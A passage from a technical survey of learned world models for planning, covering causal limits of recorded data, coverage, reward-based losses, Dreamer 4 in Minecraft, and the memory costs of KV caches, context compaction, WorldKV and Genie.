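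PPWM performed best throughout and cut the average planning time from 1.24 to 0.37 seconds. But more accurate predictions did not reliably make planning more successful. On Push-T, PPWM halved the error but raised the success rate by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance over 300 trials. On Two-Room, the fast version predicted much better than LeWorldModel but planned slightly worse. The choice of planner also affected success. When Feng and colleagues used GRASP instead of CEM on Reacher, PPWM succeeded in 39% of trials and LeWorldModel in 81%.

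A third design lets the planner vary the length of each jump. *Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLWM, a version of LeWorldModel that can predict the result of 5 to 25 basic actions in a single jump. Training starts with the shortest jumps and gradually adds longer ones. The planner can divide a plan into equal jumps, jumps of random length, or long jumps followed by short ones.

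Du and colleagues report an average gain of 13 percentage points over LeWorldModel on three tasks with goals 25 to 100 steps away. This figure uses the best way of dividing the plan for each task and distance, which could only be identified after testing. Using any one of their five planner settings throughout gives a gain of between six and nine points. That is still a clear improvement, but most of it comes from Two-Room. For example, with long jumps first, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 36% to 60% on Two-Room, but only from 8% to 12% on Push-T and from 42% to 44% on Cube.

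Du and colleagues attribute the gains to less compounding error over long horizons. But neither their plans nor Singh's covered more than 25 basic actions, so even LeWorldModel chained only five predictions. Training on longer jumps may instead have improved the latent states, since VLWM's were slightly better for reading off the block's angle in Push-T. LeWorldModel's baseline performance is also uncertain. On Two-Room, with goals 100 steps away and 50 steps allowed, it succeeded in 36% of Du and colleagues' trials, but its released checkpoint succeeded in only 12% of Singh's.

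## How much data is needed to predict the effects of actions not taken?

A planner compares several actions from the same state, but a recording shows the result of only one of them. To predict the results of the others, a world model has to use other recordings. How well this works depends on how many recordings there are and on who chose the recorded actions and why.

### Three questions about one push

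Suppose a world model learns from recordings of operators moving the cup by remote control. Half of the tables were wet. The operators could see this, but the recorded images don't show it. A push moves the cup one place on a dry table and two on a wet one. When the cup was at position 3, the operators pushed right on 90% of the dry tables but only 10% of the wet ones, because a right push from there knocks the cup off a wet table.

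*Association* describes what usually follows an action in the records. Across 100 tables, the operators pushed right on 45 dry ones and 5 wet ones, so a fall followed 5 of the 50 right pushes, or 10%.

*Intervention* concerns what will happen if the agent takes the action. An agent that pushes right without knowing about the water will knock the cup off half the tables. In symbols, P(fall | push) is 0.1 but P(fall | do(push)) is 0.5, where "do" means the agent itself sets the action.

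A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in one past case if the action had been different. In one recording, an operator pushed the cup left and it slid from 3 to 1. That table must have been wet, so a push to the right would certainly have knocked the cup off.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in a hierarchy. Oh uses a headache to illustrate the top two levels. The question "will aspirin cure it?" is about an intervention, and "was it the aspirin that cured it?" is about a counterfactual.

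A planner needs to predict the effect of an intervention, but a network trained to predict what followed each recorded action learns an association. Here it would predict a 10% risk of a fall when the real risk is 50%. More recordings of the same operators would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) sets out two conditions under which the two answers coincide. First, there must be no hidden cause of both the action and the outcome, such as the water. Second, the data must cover every action the planner might consider, in every situation where it might consider it. Recording the water would satisfy the first condition. The model could then learn the risk for wet and dry tables separately and average the two:

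$$P(\text{fall}\mid do(\text{push}))=\sum_{w}P(\text{fall}\mid \text{push},w)\,P(w)=1\times 0.5+0\times 0.5=0.5$$

Here w is either wet or dry. Choosing the recorded actions at random would also work, because the water would then not influence them. But if the operators had never pushed right on a wet table, recording the water would not help, because the data would contain no example of the result.

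### What would have happened in one case

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by three steps: inferring the random factors of the case from what happened, changing the action, and predicting the result with those factors held fixed. For a robot arm, *WhatIf* (2026) lists mass, friction, contacts and disturbances among the factors to hold fixed.

The first step needs an assumption as well as data. Suppose each push slips an extra place half the time, and each recording contains only one push. Half the tables might be wet, in which case a table where a left push slips is also one where a right push would slip. But the tables could instead be tilted, half to the left and half to the right, so that pushes slip only downhill and no table lets both pushes slip. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well, but they give opposite predictions for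 the push that wasn't made. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no amount of such data, and no larger network, can determine which explanation is right without a further assumption.

The paper's own assumption is that the hidden factor shifts the outcome by about the same amount whatever the action, as a current does to a boat. The model can then add its predicted difference between the two actions to the outcome that really occurred:

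$$\hat z_{\text{alt}}=z_{\text{obs}}+\big[\mu(z,a_{\text{alt}})-\mu(z,a_{\text{real}})\big]$$

Here z is the state before the action, $z_{\text{obs}}$ the state observed after it, and μ the model's average prediction for the real or the alternative action. From position 3, the average result is 1.5 for a left push and 4.5 for a right push, counting a fall as 5. After a left push that ended at 1, the formula gives 1 + 4.5 − 1.5 = 4 for a right push. This is correct for a tilted table but wrong for a wet one, where the cup would have fallen, because water multiplies the effect of a push instead of shifting it. The paper lists this type of failure, along with sudden contacts between objects. In four simulators that mostly met the assumption, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without the formula and 86–96% with it, with no retraining.

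Many developers of driving models call any prediction for a new route counterfactual. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on 186 simulated cases. In a typical case, another car comes out of a side street, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The other car would still have come out. But the models received only the frames from before it appeared, and their videos usually looked more like a replay in which it never came out. On a scale from 0 for such a replay to 1 for the correct one, they scored 0.38 and 0.31. Reusing parts of the later recorded frames, shifted to the new camera position, raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67. The test covers only one second, which leaves other drivers little time to react.

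Planning doesn't require counterfactuals in this strict sense, because the agent has no outcome to learn from until it acts. Such counterfactuals matter afterwards, for example when investigators want to know whether a different action would have prevented an accident.

### When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

Hidden causes create a further problem when a sequence model chooses actions as well as predicting results. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, will learn that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

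If the model now has to choose, it picks a box at random, adds this choice to its history and predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half. The model treats this choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was, even though the prize's location did not influence the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion.

Delusions can survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Let θ stand for the best lever, a for the lever pulled and o for the result. The wrong and right ways to update a belief about θ are:

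$$\text{wrong: }P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$
$$\text{right: }P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. This loss is a third as likely if lever 3 is the best lever as it is if lever 1 is, so the odds that lever 3 is best rather than lever 1 should fall to a third of their previous value. But the wrong formula also treats the pull itself as evidence. An expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best than if lever 1 were, so the formula multiplies the odds by six as well as by a third, and they double after a loss.

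Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each formula. With the wrong formula, the model settled on the best lever in only one run, and in another it pulled the same inferior lever 19 times. With the right formula, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs. The doubled odds explain why the model can get stuck on an inferior lever, but three runs are too few to show how often it does.

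The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which requires a different kind of training. The model acts, and its action goes into the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done at that point, and the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the expert's action. The model also learns to predict the observations that followed its own actions.

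Recordings can't replace the expert here, because they don't show what happens if the model opens a different box from the one recorded. Switching to a recording that starts with the model's choice doesn't help, since the prize may be in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from recordings alone, though they expect delusions to matter little where observations reveal the hidden fact.

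A world model that takes actions as inputs but doesn't predict them still needs suitable data. If it learned only from the expert's recordings, it too would predict a prize in every box.

### Covering whole sequences or single steps

Even without hidden causes, the data must cover what a plan would do. *Trajectory coverage* means that the data contain whole action sequences like the planned one. *State-action coverage* means only that the data contain each planned action in the state where the plan would use it, even if the examples come from different recordings.

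The cup has 3^10 = 59,049 possible ten-step action sequences, so a random ten-step trial matches a given sequence once in 59,049 trials on average. If all tables are dry, a model that predicts one step at a time needs examples of only 18 state-action pairs, three actions at each of six positions. Seeing all 18 takes about 63 trials on average if each trial is one random action from a random position. The model can then predict the outcome of any of the 59,049 sequences by chaining single-step predictions.

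Researchers express both kinds of coverage as ratios, where a larger number means worse coverage:

$$C_{\text{trajectory}}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)},\qquad C_{\text{state-action}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

π is the plan or policy to evaluate, $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data, and each d is the share of steps spent on a given state-action pair. For a fixed ten-step plan and random data, the first ratio is 59,049. If the data cover the 18 pairs evenly, the second is at most 18. The simulation lemma depends only on one-step errors at the pairs a plan visits, which is why state-action coverage can be enough.

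This saving depends on the state containing everything relevant. If an image doesn't show the water, "cup at 3" covers two different situations, and no number of examples will distinguish them. Camera images also almost never repeat exactly, so a real model has to generalise from similar states instead of filling in a table with 18 entries.

### Losses that check only rewards

A loss that measures only errors in predicted rewards can remove the advantage of learning from single steps. Jiang proved two propositions about the loss used by MuZero, which searches using predicted rewards and values.

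The first is that the true model can lose to a false one when outcomes are random. In the coin-toss example from the discussion of compounding error, the true model had an average squared error of 0.5 and the false one 0.25. The reason is that the loss compares a real reward r with a separately simulated reward $\hat r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\hat r)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\mathbb{E}[\hat r]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$$

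Both models predict the right average, so the first term is zero, and the real coin contributes 0.25 for each. The true model also simulates a coin, which adds another 0.25, while the false model adds nothing because it always predicts half a point. The loss therefore penalises a model for simulating chance correctly, and more data can't remove the penalty.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found the same unwanted term in a family of losses that train models to predict values. They estimate the term by simulating several outcomes, then subtract it. In the coin example, subtracting it would only produce a tie at 0.25, so another part of the loss, such as predicting the coin itself, would have to rule out the false model. They also proved that a model without randomness can correctly predict average values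 one step ahead in a random environment, which helps justify the deterministic models that MuZero and its successors use.

Jiang's second proposition covers deterministic environments. Suppose an agent chooses left or right H times, and only the last choice affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model predicts every reward correctly, except that it predicts 100 for choosing right every time. Random choices produce that sequence once in 2^H trials on average. With 20 steps, that is about once in a million, so 10,000 recordings have about a 1% chance of exposing the error. A planner that used the false model would choose right every time and earn 0 instead of the predicted 100.

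State-action coverage is excellent in this example because each step has only one real state, and the data contain both actions in that state about equally often. Training with a loss on the predicted next states would reveal the model's error almost immediately, because the model predicts different states after left and right when the real next state is the same.

Jiang considers the objection that the false model's extra states never appear in the data, so the data cover less than they seem to. He finds this reasonable but replies that a model trained to predict the next state can still learn from the same data. A latent model could also keep its false record of past actions in a vector that the loss never compares with an observation. An agent that keeps collecting data would soon try the overrated sequence and discover the error, but one trained only on recordings wouldn't.

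### Making predictions depend on the action

A model can predict the next state with little error without learning what actions do. If an object moves only slightly between frames, the model can ignore the action and copy the current latent state. It would then predict the same result for every candidate action, so the planner would have no basis for choosing among them.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, changed the training of LeWorldModel to prevent this. Their predictor outputs only the change in the latent state, $\hat z_{t+1}=z_t+f(z_t,a_t)$, so it doesn't have to reproduce everything that stays the same. Two extra networks then try to recover the action from $z_t$ and the predicted $\hat z_{t+1}$, which is impossible if the prediction ignored the action. One recovers the action vector at whatever scale the model gives it, and the other recovers a standardised version. The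 full loss is:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{1}L_{\text{SIGReg}}+\lambda_{2}L_{\text{recover}}+\lambda_{3}L_{\text{recover, standardised}}$$

The extra networks are used only for training, and the CEM planner stays the same. Qiu and colleagues tested several versions on Cube, training each one three times. In the hard starts, the gripper begins away from the cube, and in most of them the cube is also moved.

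| Version | Usual starts | Hard starts |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 73.3% | 3.7% |
| With both recovery losses | 83.3% | 14.4% |
| Predicting changes | 82.7% | 34.7% |
| Predicting changes, standardised recovery | 89.3% | 54.7% |
| Full AD-WM | 90.7% | 52.0% |

Predicting changes and recovering the standardised action produce most of the gain, and the other recovery loss seems to add little. All versions learned from the same recordings, so the improvement didn't require more data. But INTACT, a rival method that can output actions without any search, averaged 67% on the same hard starts. AD-WM and INTACT were about equal at the second-largest displacement of the cube, and AD-WM was clearly ahead only at the largest, 25% to 10%.

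LeWorldModel had the lowest one-step prediction error of the versions tested but the fewest successes, while the full AD-WM had the highest error. This comparison is only rough because each model's error is measured in its own latent space. The simulator performance of the best of a model's 30 top-ranked candidates predicted success better, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 15 trained models. How well a model ranked all 300 candidates did not predict success, presumably because CEM discards all but the top 30.

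Success rose less on other tasks, by seven or eight points on Reacher and Two-Room, and fell from 94% to 92% on Push-T. On a real robot arm, the same changes to V-JEPA 2-AC raised pick-and-place success from 19 to 32 out of 45 trials. This is a large gain, but the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages and tested the two models in separate blocks instead of a random order. Comparing actions before taking any of them is interventional reasoning, although the paper's title calls the method "counterfactual" planning.

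### Learning Minecraft from recordings alone

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests how much an agent can learn from a fixed set of recordings. Its agent, Dreamer 4, was trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. They have to gather wood and then make a series of better tools before they can mine one.

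The data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as items obtained. Training had three stages:

1. A transformer with 1.6 billion weights learned to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network also learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool.
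3. The policy then trained in imagination, on rollouts in which the network predicted both the frames and the rewards.

The second stage avoids misleading associations in two ways. The policy was trained on recordings that accomplished one of the tasks, but frame prediction was trained only on an unselected sample, because successful recordings alone would make the model too optimistic. The network also wasn't given the current task when predicting frames. Otherwise it could have predicted a new tool from the player's intention instead of from the actions that make one.

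Hafner and colleagues ran the trained Dreamer 4 agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game. A policy built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after learning from the same recordings. OpenAI's VPT, which had imitated 270,000 hours of web video, rarely got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4's policy also did better with training in imagination than with imitation of the players alone, and it improved most on the hardest items.

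In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the video needs action labels. They trained the model on all 2,541 hours but hid the actions for most of them. They then compared its predictions for the next 16 frames with the real video, measuring pixel accuracy and structural similarity. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained with no action labels and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

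| Action labels | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Ordinary game world only, tested in two others | 76% | 80% |

The last row shows that the model can apply what it learned about actions to worlds where it had no action labels. All its labels came from Minecraft's ordinary world, but it was tested on the Nether and the End, which have different landscapes and materials and which it had seen only in unlabelled video. That video was necessary, because a model trained without it predicted the Nether poorly.

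The agent that found diamonds had labels for all 2,541 hours. The experiment with 100 hours of labels tested only predictions, over less than a second of play, so it does not show that 100 hours are enough to find diamonds. Minecraft is also a favourable case, because the players saw the same screen as the model, so few hidden causes could influence their actions. The world model still had clear faults. It used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

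### What unlabelled video can and cannot teach

A model can learn from unlabelled video what objects look like, how they move and which changes are common. The video doesn't show which of those changes an agent caused, or which commands would cause them again.

*Latent action models* are designed to recover the missing actions. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Ideally the code would represent the action, but it can also capture anything else that helps predict the second frame, such as a moving camera or a passing car. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) relates a simplified version of the method to principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the largest variations in the data, whatever their cause.

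Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, for a similar simplified model, the best code always contains some information about irrelevant changes. They also tested a real latent action model on pairs of videos that showed different robots making the same movement. They computed a code from a first frame with one robot and a second frame with the other, then had the model make a prediction from the first frame and that code. The robot in the predicted frame resembled the second robot, so the code had carried over its appearance as well as its movement.

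A small number of action labels reduces this problem, because a code that has to match real actions can't vary freely with the background. An encoder that is less sensitive to the background, such as DINOv2, also helps. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), more video alone doesn't determine what the codes represent. V-JEPA 2-AC trains its encoder on unlabelled video and its predictor on a much smaller set of labelled robot recordings.

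Labelling the actions doesn't remove hidden causes, however. Even if every push were labelled, the risk of a fall estimated from the operators' recordings would still be 10%. A hundred random right pushes from position 3 would be enough to estimate the risk at between roughly 40% and 60%, but about 50 cups would be lost.

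## How much of the past must a world model remember, and at what cost?

Many facts that the current image doesn't show were visible earlier. Suppose a robot puts the cup in the left of two identical drawers, closes the drawer, works elsewhere in the kitchen for two minutes and then has to fetch the cup. The current image shows two closed drawers, and it would look the same if the cup were in the right one. If the robot uses both drawers equally often, the best possible estimates with and without the history are:

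$$P(\text{left}\mid o_t)=0.5,\qquad P(\text{left}\mid h_t)=1$$

Here $o_t$ is the current image and $h_t$ is the history, which includes the moment when the robot put the cup away. Without the history, opening the left drawer and opening the right one get the same expected score, however long the planner searches. A wrong guess does little harm here, because the robot can look inside the drawer and replan. It would do more harm if the robot did not remember a glass standing behind a door it was about to push open.

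The plan has only two steps, opening the drawer and grasping the cup, but it depends on a frame that is two minutes old. Planning over a short horizon can therefore still need a long history. V-JEPA 2-AC uses four frames per second and 258 tokens per frame, so two minutes of history would take 480 frames, or nearly 124,000 tokens.

### What a transformer stores

In each layer of a transformer, attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the layer compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds. With causal attention, later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a program can compute them once and keep them in a KV cache. It doesn't need to keep the queries, because each token uses its query only once.

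Every token adds one key and one value to the cache in every block. The size of the cache in bytes is therefore:

$$M=2NLD\rho$$

N is the number of blocks, L is the number of tokens in the history, D is the width of the model (the count of numbers in each key or value across all attention heads), and ρ is the number of bytes per number. The 2 accounts for the key and the value.

The main example in Tirmazi's *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) is a small transformer with 8 blocks, a width of 384 and four bytes per number. Each step of its history takes 9 tokens, so its window of 128 steps holds 1,152 tokens:

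$$2\times 8\times 1{,}152\times 384\times 4=28{,}311{,}552\ \text{bytes}\approx 28.3\ \text{MB}$$

The cache uses this memory to save time. It lets the network produce each new token without reprocessing the whole history, so the work per token grows in proportion to L instead of the square of L.

### What a search adds

A planner needs room for imagined futures as well as for the past. Take a model with the same dimensions but a slightly longer window, and let CEM simulate 300 candidates of ten steps each. Ten steps are 90 tokens, and each token takes 24,576 bytes, so the candidates add:

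$$300\times 90\times 24{,}576\ \text{bytes}\approx 664\ \text{MB}$$

All the candidates start from the same history, so the planner can store that part once, for a total of 692 MB. Copying the history into every branch would take 9.2 GB. Later rounds of CEM can overwrite the branches of earlier rounds, so 30 rounds need no more memory than one. Simulating 30 candidates at a time would reduce the branches to 66 MB but require ten sequential batches.

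Video models need far more memory. *WorldKV* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that LingBot-World-Fast, a video world model with 14 billion weights, needs about 3.4 GB for every three compressed frames. One minute of history takes more than 200 GB, which exceeds the memory of a B200, one of Nvidia's large data-centre processors. If a planner used this model to simulate 300 candidates, each three compressed frames long, the candidates alone would take about a terabyte. This is a strong practical reason to plan with compact latent states, such as LeWorldModel's single vector of 192 numbers per frame.

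### Remembering a room or guessing it

A large cache is worth keeping only if the model uses the old frames in it, which is hard to test. Suppose a model generates a room, the user leaves and comes back, and the room looks the same. The model may have retrieved the earlier frame from its history, but it may also have memorised a similar room in training or inferred the room from other recent frames.

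Tirmazi designed a benchmark to separate these explanations. Each world is an 8 × 8 grid of video game rooms, and each room has 16 × 16 tiles, which come in eight types such as rock and water. At each step, an observer walks through a randomly chosen door into a neighbouring room, turning back only at dead ends. The model must predict the room behind the door. Every test uses newly generated worlds, so a model can't have memorised their rooms.

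To rule out guessing from recent frames, Tirmazi scores each prediction twice. The first time, the model receives its normal history. The second time, it receives the same five latest steps, but everything before them comes from a different world. The retrieval gain is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta=\text{accuracy}_{\text{true history}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{swapped history}}$$

If a model got 90% of a room right with its true history and 40% with the swapped one, the gain would be 0.5. A model that relied on recent frames would do about equally well with both histories, so its gain would be near zero. As a check, Tirmazi measured the gain for rooms last visited more than 128 steps earlier, which had dropped out of the window. It was between 0.03 and 0.06, so the method is unlikely to produce false positives.

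### Fitting a longer past into the same window

Coding agents such as Claude Code face a similar limit, and shorten their record of a session when it no longer fits. Tirmazi adapted this method, called context compaction, to world models. It works outside the model and doesn't change any weights:

1. A separate program records every frame and action, and uses the actions to track which room the observer is in.
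2. If the observer has visited a room several times, the program keeps only the latest frame.
3. The program looks for a short walk that passes through every visited room and ends at the current one.
4. It gives the model this walk, with the stored frames and matching actions, in place of the real history.

For example, the route A, B, A, B, C, B, C, D, C, D becomes A, B, C, D. The third step is needed because the models had trained only on walks between neighbouring rooms, so an unordered list of rooms would have been unlike anything in their training data.

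Tirmazi tested four model designs, each with about 14 million weights and three training runs. For rooms last visited 128 to 511 steps earlier, compaction before every prediction raised the gain from almost zero to between 0.39 and 0.51. Compacting only when the window was full raised it slightly more, to between 0.44 and 0.54. The models could therefore retrieve rooms from up to four times as far back as their window reached, without retraining. Cutting the history to the same length by dropping the oldest steps gave almost no gain, so the shorter input doesn't explain the improvement.

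Waiting to compact until the window is full also saves time. In these models, a token's key and value depend on its position in the window, so once the window is full, each new step shifts all the others by one place and invalidates the whole cache. The standard model takes about 15 milliseconds to process a full window from scratch and about 6 to add one step to an existing cache. When compaction was delayed until necessary, the model had to rebuild the cache on only 8 of 512 steps.

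The benchmark is an ideal case for compaction, as Tirmazi acknowledges. Each world has only 64 rooms, so a walk through all the visited rooms took about 80 steps. The program also had the grid, so it never had to determine whether two images showed the same place. A robot with a moving camera would have to do that first. Keeping only the latest frame of each place would also discard the order of past events, which matters if the planner needs to estimate how fast a sink is filling.

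### Sliding windows inside the model

Another way to save memory is to make the cache itself smaller. In *sliding-window attention*, a block attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so its cache stops growing. Tirmazi compared the standard design, in which all eight blocks attend to the full 128 steps, with a more compact decoder-decoder model. Its four lower blocks attend only to the latest two steps, and its four upper blocks attend to the full history but share a single set of keys and values. The decoder-decoder model can hold 1,020 steps in 28.3 MB.

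The compact design is better when memory is scarce. With 3.5 MB for the cache, the standard model can hold only 16 steps, while the compact one holds all 128 and can retrieve rooms from up to 127 steps back. But when both have the full 128 steps, the standard model makes better use of them. For rooms last visited 64 to 127 steps earlier, its gain was 0.54, compared with 0.39 for the compact model.

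This trade-off changed when the models had to work from their own predictions. In these tests, the history contained the real frame from the first visit to each room and the model's predictions from later visits. When the observer repeatedly walked loops of 128 steps, the two designs without sliding windows kept gains of 0.28 to 0.42. The two with sliding windows in their lower blocks fell to 0.09 or less, with or without compaction. Even on eight-step loops, the sliding-window designs reached at most 0.14, while the others stayed at 0.33 or above.

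Two of the four designs differ only in whether the lower blocks use sliding windows, so the loss comes from the windows. Tirmazi's experiments don't show why, or how much a planner would lose. In MPC, the history consists of real observations and only the last few steps of each rollout are predictions, which is a milder condition than a long session full of predicted frames. The windows also covered only two steps, and longer ones might do less damage.

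### Retrieving parts of the cache

A model can also keep a short window for speed and bring back older material when it becomes relevant. WorldKV (Yi et al.) does this with existing video models and requires no training.

1. The model generates three compressed frames at a time, and WorldKV stores their keys and values together with the camera's position and direction.
2. WorldKV keeps the first of the three frames in full. From the other two, it keeps only the 25% of tokens that are least similar to the first frame, which halves the storage.
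3. When the camera returns to an earlier viewpoint, WorldKV finds the stored frames with the most similar position and direction.
4. It puts their keys and values back into the window, next to those of the very first frames and the most recent ones.

Yi and colleagues tested this on 60 combinations of a scene and a camera route, with every route returning to an earlier viewpoint at least once. They compared the frames from the return with those from the first visit. The similarity below is a standard measure of pixel accuracy in decibels, and an increase of three decibels means about half the squared error.

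| Model | Memory | Frames per second | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World-Fast | Sliding window | 5.05 | 12.2 |
| | Full cache | 2.36 | 15.9 |
| | WorldKV | 4.78 | 15.7 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Sliding window | 18.87 | 11.4 |
| | Full cache | 7.82 | 13.7 |
| | WorldKV | 16.25 | 14.1 |

WorldKV was about twice as fast as the full cache and roughly as consistent. As Tirmazi points out, this kind of comparison isn't enough by itself to distinguish retrieval from guessing. But each model's three versions have the same weights and differ only in which parts of the past they can use, so the gap between the sliding window and the other two is good evidence of retrieval. The result for Matrix-Game-2.0 is more surprising, because the model was trained with a window of only six frames and could still use much older ones.

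WorldKV's total storage grows with the history. Even after compression, a minute of LingBot-World-Fast would take more than 100 GB, although most of it can sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. Searching by viewpoint would find the earlier view of the open drawer. But if the robot had later watched someone carry the cup to another room, the search might miss those frames because their camera position could be very different. Yi and colleagues tried another method, choosing frames by how well they match the model's current attention queries, which might find such events. This method also clearly beat a sliding window.

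### Memories of fixed size

The memory vector of a recurrent network such as Dreamer's stays the same size however long the history is, so branching into many candidate plans takes little memory. A vector of 4,000 four-byte numbers takes 16 kB, so 300 candidates would need less than 5 MB.

The difficulty is choosing what to keep. Each tile in Tirmazi's worlds is one of eight types and takes three bits, so all 64 rooms would fit in about 6 kB, less than 1/4,000 the size of the standard model's cache. A 16 kB vector could hold them in principle, but the network would have to learn to record each room as the observer passes through and preserve it through hundreds of updates, without any sign of which room will matter later. A KV cache avoids this choice by keeping everything in the window. The car-racing controller from 2018 drove much worse without its recurrent memory, but that memory probably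 helped by capturing recent motion, such as the car's speed, rather than by recalling distant places.

*Associative memory* looks up stored content by its similarity to the current input. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemWM*, add one to LeWorldModel. It has ten slots, each a vector of 192 numbers, and the current latent state determines how much each slot contributes:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i(z_t)\,\Gamma_i$$

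$\Gamma_i$ is a slot, $A_i$ is its weight and $m_t$ is the retrieved memory, which the predictor uses along with the action. MemWM averaged 89.9% success on the four usual tasks, compared with 85.8% for LeWorldModel. The largest gain was on Cube, from 74% to 81.3%, while Push-T hardly changed. On Reacher, MemWM still succeeded 88% of the time when the goal was 50 steps away instead of 25. Across the tasks, its success rate fell less than LeWorldModel's as the distance grew.

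This memory could not help the robot find its cup, because the slots are trained weights that don't change during an episode. The model would retrieve the same $m_t$ for two kitchens that look the same now, even if the cup were in a different drawer in each. The slots seem to represent typical stages of a task. In Push-T, for example, one slot is most active as the pusher approaches the block and another when it starts pushing. The tasks don't require much recall either, and in Two-Room the image shows the entire floor plan. MemWM also runs its predictor twice per step, once with the memory and once with the action, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

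### What Google DeepMind reports for Genie

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that people or agents can explore in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that the worlds remain largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. In one example, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view. They describe this consistency as emergent because Genie 3 generates each frame from the description and the user's actions, without an explicit 3D model of the scene.

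Genie 4 followed in October 2026 with sound and more realistic scenes, but shorter sessions. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of "around a minute of continuous interaction", down from a few minutes in Genie 3. That is too short for an agent to practise the two-minute drawer task. The page gives no separate figure for visual memory, but warns that details and object permanence can drift, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around a scene.

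*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects errors that viewers found in the launch footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round within about 11 seconds. These anecdotes can't show how often such errors occur. Google DeepMind's own figures are also limited, because neither page describes a controlled test of whether the model retrieves an earlier view or generates a plausible new one.

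## Does looking ahead make agents perform better?

Planning with a world model takes computing time at every decision, so it is worthwhile only if the agent does better than with a policy alone. This is hard to test because an agent that looks ahead often also has extra training or extra information about its goal, and either could explain a better score. For example, HWM matched robot policies trained on far more data, but its goal was given as a photograph, while theirs were given as sentences. The most useful experiments keep the agent the same and change only how it uses its world model.

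### Using a world model without searching

Training in imagination moves the work from decision time to training:

1. The training program takes a latent state from a recording as a starting point.
2. The policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward. They alternate in this way for H steps.
3. The program adds up the predicted rewards, plus a value estimate for everything after the last step.
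4. It adjusts the policy's weights, φ, to favour the actions that led to higher totals.

In symbols, the policy learns to maximise:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_{t+k}+\gamma^H V(z_{t+H})\Big],\quad a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid z),\quad z'\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid z,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, V is the value estimate, γ is the discount factor and z′ is the predicted next state. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft this way.

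Once trained, the policy needs only one pass through a network per decision, while the CEM search on Push-T makes 54,000 predictions per plan. Training the policy on a billion imagined steps would take as many predictions as about 18,500 plans, which an agent planning once per second would make in just over five hours. Training in imagination therefore soon saves computation on a task that the agent repeats often, although this estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the policy. A new goal usually requires more training, however, and the policy can learn to exploit the world model's mistakes, much as a search does.

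A *world-action model* predicts actions and future observations together. Zhu writes their joint probability in two equivalent ways, here with the task left out:

$$p(o_{t+1},a_t\mid h_t)=\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)\,p(a_t\mid h_t,o_{t+1})$$

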